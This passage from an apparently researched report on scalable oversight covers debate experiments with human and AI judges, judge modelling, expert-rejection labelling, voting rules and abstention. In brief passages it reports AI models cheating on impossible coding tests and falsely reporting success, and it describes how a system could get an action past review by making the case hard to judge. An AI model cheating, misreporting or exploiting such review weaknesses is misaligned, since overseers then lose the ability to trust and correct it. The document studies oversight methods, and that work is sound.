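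The participants may not have been supervising the assistant much. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations about exam questions and found that people sent fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy raises the combined score without anybody catching a mistake, and it stops working when the model knows more than the person about everything.

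In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 106 people 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts had verified the correct answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check. Participants answered 73% of the questions correctly with the suggestions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

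Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. In this report's terms, they treated a neutral source as though it entailed the answer.

Debate has produced better results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. They judged 121 claims about the disease, sometimes after a debate between two AI systems and sometimes after talking to a single AI consultant that argued for a randomly assigned side. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while their accuracy after consultancy was about 60%. Among people with mainstream views, 9% of debates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of consultancies. Each claim had an answer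 that experts had checked against scientific papers, even though the public disputes these topics.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 human judgments on little-known developments in science and technology. The questions again had known answers, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy changed it from 51% to 49%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

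AI judges gained less in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues used detective stories with known culprits, so all of these experiments measured whether judges found an agreed answer. They provide little evidence about questions without one. Accuracy is undefined for those questions, so researchers would need to test something else, such as whether two separate panels reach the same verdict after different debates on the same question. A verdict that depends on which debater argues better isn't a useful signal.

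The experiments show that judges can disagree even when a question has an agreed answer. After the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, 58% of judges gave the right answer and 42% gave the wrong one, close to the 55/45 split in the example above.

### Modelling unreliable judges

A developer can estimate how each judge tends to err and correct for it. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post, proposes doing this for debate with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from the judge's readiness to say "yes". Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Then

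ability = z(share of supported claims accepted) − z(share of unsupported claims accepted)

A judge who accepts 84% of supported claims and 16% of unsupported ones has an ability of 1 − (−1) = 2. A more lenient judge who accepts 98% of supported claims and 50% of unsupported ones also has an ability of about 2. The two will often disagree, although they are equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. A developer can adjust for leniency instead of discarding one of them as careless.

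But the calculation requires a set of claims already known to be supported or unsupported. On contested claims, a developer can estimate which judges are stricter, but not which are right. Modelling individual judges also can't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

### Asking experts what they can rule out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that specialists can often reject an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but not know what it is.

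For a question with K possible answers, their method picks one answer at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the question has one answer that is ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the answer that was ruled out. Then its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Three of the options are wrong, so when the system answers incorrectly, it picks the ruled-out one only a third of the time. If it picks that option on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30%.

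Each rejection carries less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2) / A) rejections, or about 3.9 times as many in this example. When Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an accuracy of 68.8%, and ordinary labels gave 70.4%. On a small set of financial reports with 16 possible industries, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. They generated the "expert" rejections from answer keys, so the experiments test the mathematics but not how well real experts reject wrong answers.

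Real mistakes could matter a lot because the formula magnifies them. If 5% of the rejections in the four-option example ruled out the correct answer, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%.

The idea suits some entailment disputes well. None of the 100 readers chose entailment for the pair about the men at the bar, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a source supports a claim. The idea doesn't help with the parachute pair, where people disagree about whether the source supports the claim. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method breaks down when the right answer is ambiguous, and that it needs questions with a fixed set of options.

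### More reviewers, stricter votes and abstention

An overseer can send close votes to more people. In the chain with one 55/45 step, suppose every three-to-two vote goes to 100 new reviewers, whose majority decides. About one step per chain would qualify, so the total number of judgments would roughly double. The chance of getting the whole chain right would rise from 58% to about 76%. Even with unlimited reviewers, the chance would not exceed 87%, because 13% of the time at least four of the first five people vote for the minority view on the 55/45 step, so it never goes to the new reviewers.

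Requiring more votes at each step blocks more bad arguments but also more good ones. In the table, 95% of people accept each sound step, and 45% accept the flawed one.

| Votes needed at each step | Sound 20-step chain passes | Chain with one contested flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 98% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 63% | 8.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A strict rule is therefore affordable only for short arguments, or for long ones whose steps almost nobody disputes.

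Extra reviewers seem to help most when they vote separately. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes and found that debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43% to 63%. When judges discussed the question after reading the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

Adding AI reviewers is cheaper, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions on which one automated judge had been confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of the reference labels could be mistaken, but agreement this close still means the extra judges added almost no information. Using varied judges may help a little. In Carro and colleagues' study,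 discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied AI judges from 58% to 64%, but it didn't help seven copies of the same model.

An overseer can also decline to judge a case when unsure. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgments remained. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to disagreement, since the annotators in Riedler and colleagues' study were still fairly confident when they split three to two.

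What happens after an overseer abstains matters as much as when it abstains. If it blocks an action whenever reviewers can't agree, disagreement causes delays and prevents some useful work. If the action goes ahead by default, a system can get it past review by making the case hard to judge.

### Do serious failures fall where people agree?

Oversight could prevent disasters without settling every dispute, if nearly everyone recognises the failures that matter most. People may disagree about whether a cook is frying a pork chop, but hardly anyone would defend an AI system that deletes a customer's files and lies about it.

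Some evidence supports this. Most pairs in ordinary datasets aren't contested, and many known failures of AI systems are clear once someone notices them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They consider many such errors relatively easy to catch at present.

But a serious failure doesn't always leave clear evidence. Everyone may agree that sabotage is unacceptable and still disagree about whether a particular set of logs shows it. Deciding that requires judging what a text supports, which is no easier when the stakes are high.

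Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the most important safety decisions are of this kind. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer has to infer from indirect tests how it will behave in the real world, and reasonable experts may disagree about what the tests imply. Suppose a dangerous system would pass each of five tests 20% of the time. It would pass all five 0.032% of the time if the tests are independent, but 20% of the time if they all share the same blind spot. Two experts could accept every individual result and still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of 625, because they disagree about how closely the tests are related. Splitting the question into smaller ones wouldn't remove this disagreement, which is about how to combine the answers.

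The reply is probably right about many everyday failures and weakest when people are deciding whether to trust a new system. None of the experiments with human judges tested it directly. Researchers could test it by collecting cases in which a serious failure later came to light, mixing them with harmless cases, and showing reviewers only the evidence available at the time. If reviewers mostly agreed on the serious cases, and were right, disagreement on the other cases would matter much less.
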